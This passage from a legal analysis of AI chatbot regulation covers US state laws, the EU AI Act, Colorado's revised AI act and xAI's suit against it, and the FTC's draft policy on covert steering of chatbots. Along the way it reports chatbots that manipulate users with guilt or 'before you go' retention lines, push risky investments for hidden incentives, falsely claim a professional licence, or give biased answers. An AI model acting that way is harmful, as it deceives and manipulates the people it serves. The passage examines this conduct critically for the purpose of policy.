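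How a law defines the products it covers may matter as much as the safeguards it requires. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. A law that covers only apps sold as companions would not apply to a general assistant that a lonely teenager uses as a companion, as Adam Raine allegedly did.

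### Manipulative techniques and "harmful" replies

Europe has the most direct ban on manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

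The harm requirement excludes much of what researchers have measured. A companion chatbot that says "before you go" to keep a user for an extra minute probably does no significant harm, and neither does an airline chatbot that uses guilt to sell an upgrade. A chatbot with a hidden incentive to push risky investments could qualify if its users lost their savings. Article 5 covers techniques that either aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, so it can apply even when nobody planned the result, though the word "purposefully" may still require some evidence about the system's design.

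American legislators have been more cautious. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use. FIRE complained that the bill did not define "rewarding" features and would leave developers unsure what it restricted. The legislature removed the restriction before passing the bill.

New York's S 5668 would instead fine a company when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply causes demonstrable harm to the user. Officials could apply it only by reading the reply and judging its message, so a court would probably treat the law as content based. FIRE points out that the law could punish even a true statement. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell a woman that her husband's behaviour is abusive, and she might suffer greatly from the divorce that follows.

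The bill's defenders can argue that it requires an actual injury, unlike the law against lying about medals that the Supreme Court struck down in *Alvarez*. That argument would help in a case about false statements on drug doses, where a narrower law might succeed. But it does little to defend the word "harmful", which has no obvious limit. FIRE also mentions proposals to forbid training chatbots to provide "emotional support", which would regulate the tone of a conversation as well as its content.

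Laws restricting political speech have faced strict scrutiny even when presented as rules about AI. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a satirist challenged California's restrictions on AI-generated election content, and a federal court struck them down, including their disclosure requirements. States have had more success with narrower rules about images. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude pictures, citing the state's interest in protecting the public, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That decision may not help states much with chatbots, because most chatbot replies, unlike sexualised images of real people, do not injure someone who never agreed to them.

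The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defective designs or inadequate warnings, rather than list forbidden replies. For claims under the statute, this would settle whether a chatbot is a product, a question courts have faced since *Garcia*. Defendants could still raise a First Amendment defence, because Congress cannot take away a constitutional right by changing a definition.

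### Posing as a licensed professional

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The law would apply to a character like Emilie, who gave a Pennsylvania investigator an invalid licence number. Unless the character is obviously fictional, a false claim about a commercial service has little constitutional protection, and the state can enforce the law without judging the advice itself.

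Bans on AI therapy itself are more vulnerable to free speech challenges. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Colorado restricted AI in psychotherapy in 2026. Vivek reports that it also barred public and private insurers from covering psychotherapy conducted by AI.

States have long argued that such rules regulate treatment, even when the treatment consists of words. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) weakened that argument. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to her conversations with clients. The law allowed her to support a young client's gender transition but not to help the client avoid one. The Supreme Court reasoned that her licence did not turn her speech into conduct. It held that, applied to talk therapy, the law discriminated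 by viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have examined it much more strictly.

The Illinois ban differs because it applies regardless of the therapist's opinion. The state can argue that it is controlling who may practise, as it does when it stops an unqualified person from opening a clinic. But after *Chiles*, a company can argue that a conversation about sadness is speech, and a ban that depends on whether the conversation is therapeutic may look content based. Colorado's payment rule is safer because it governs what insurance pays for and leaves people free to talk to a chatbot.

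### Colorado and discriminatory output

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. After repeated delays, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

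The replacement mostly requires companies to inform people and offer them a review. Suppose the airline uses a language model to score job applicants in Denver. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the airline to tell them beforehand that it uses such a system. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct false personal data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and "does not default to the system output".

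Developers must describe their system's intended uses, training data and known limitations to the businesses that deploy it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Discrimination claims still fall under existing law, and the new act divides fault between developer and deployer.

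Many of the unequal answers that experiments have found would escape the law:

- **Vouchers.** The act covers employment, education, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. An airline that gives smaller vouchers to people who write in a dialect is outside it.
- **Salary advice.** A chatbot that tells a woman to request less money is advising her, not deciding anything about her.
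- **Care notes.** The act exempts a system that only summarises information for human review without producing a score or recommendation, even if the summary plays down a woman's illness.
- **General chatbots.** The act exempts a chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for such decisions, if its usage policy forbids them. The developer is therefore probably safe when a manager pastes in 50 résumés. The manager is less safe, because the manager did intend to use it for a decision.

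xAI, the developer of Grok, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. The complaint, quoted in Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), calls the law an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists claims of compelled speech, viewpoint discrimination, vagueness, unequal treatment and interference with interstate commerce.

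The federal government joined the case on the equal protection claim, objecting that the law required companies to prevent even unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026).

No judge has ruled on these claims yet. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in April with the parties' agreement, bars Colorado from enforcing either version against violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state finishes its rules. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on those rules for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Companies may therefore owe the new duties in January before anyone can enforce them.

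The amendments weaken xAI's free speech case. A notice that software helped to reject an applicant is factual, and a right to human review affects decisions rather than speech. The law may not cover Grok unless xAI offers it for such decisions. xAI's argument would be much stronger against a law that required Grok to give particular answers about race.

### Federal pressure on state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 aims to replace state AI laws with a lighter national policy. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge the state laws in court, and the department's intervention in Colorado fits that plan. The order cannot override a state law by itself, since that takes a court ruling or a valid federal law. Under the order, officials are also not to propose overriding state protections for children, which leaves many laws on companion chatbots outside its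 main target.

The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain how federal consumer law applies when a state requires companies to alter their models' "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) published a draft policy statement on 1 July and took comments until the end of that month. Under the draft's theory, as Inside Privacy (2026) explains, customers expect a chatbot to aim for accuracy and objectivity, and companies encourage that expectation. A company that secretly steers its chatbot towards another goal may therefore be deceiving them. Hallucinations generally do not count as deception, because they result from the technology's limits.

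Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), obeying a state law would not excuse deceptive steering. The statement names Colorado's revised act as a possible reason for such steering, but also says that a clear disclosure of the model's aims may prevent the deception.

ICLE, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, agrees that a national policy might be better than 50 state ones. But it argues that the First Amendment protects companies' choices about training and political content from the FTC as well as from Colorado. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others tell users that answers may be wrong, which makes it harder to show that they broke a promise of accuracy. It also knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also obeying federal consumer law. The FTC's own suggestion of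 a disclosure supports this, because a company could obey both by changing its model for Colorado and telling its customers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". A hiring tool illustrates their concern. If a developer retrains a model to stop it favouring men's résumés, an official could call the change ideological distortion or the removal of an error, and no fact about who deserves an interview would settle which it was.

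The theory is more useful when the hidden goal is commercial, as when a seller secretly pays for favourable answers, because the FTC can prove the payment without deciding any political question. Such a case would address a form of manipulation that most chatbot statutes do not cover.

### Harms, rules and likely scrutiny

The last column gives the test American courts would probably apply. European courts would instead ask whether a limit on expression is necessary and proportionate. No leading chatbot statute covers coercion, so the table lists existing criminal law.

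| Harm | Rule | Likely level of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Fines for "misleading" replies, as in New York's S 5668 | Strict, unless a narrower law follows a traditional exception such as fraud or defamation |
| Deception about being human | Notices under SB 243 and New York's law | Lenient review under *Zauderer*, or a stricter test if a court treats the conversation as more than commercial speech |
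| False professional licence | California's AB 489 | Little or no protection for a misleading commercial claim; more for obvious fiction |
| Unlicensed AI therapy | Illinois's ban | Uncertain after *Chiles*, and possibly strict |
| Manipulation | A ban like the EU's Article 5 | Strict if officials must judge the message; lenient for disclosure of paid influence |
| Encouragement of suicide | Crisis referrals and duties to block content | Lenient or intermediate for referrals; probably strict for blocking content |
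| Sexual content for minors | Age checks | Intermediate under *Paxton* if the material is obscene for minors |
| Minors' dependence on companions | The GUARD Act's age checks and ban | Uncertain for the checks; probably strict for the ban |
| Coercion | Laws against threats and extortion | No protection for true threats or extortion, if the state proves the required state of mind |
| Discrimination in decisions | Colorado's notices and human review | Lenient for factual notices; ordinary review of economic regulation for the decision itself |
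| Demeaning or politically slanted answers | A duty to change the views a chatbot expresses | Strict, whether a state or the FTC imposes it |
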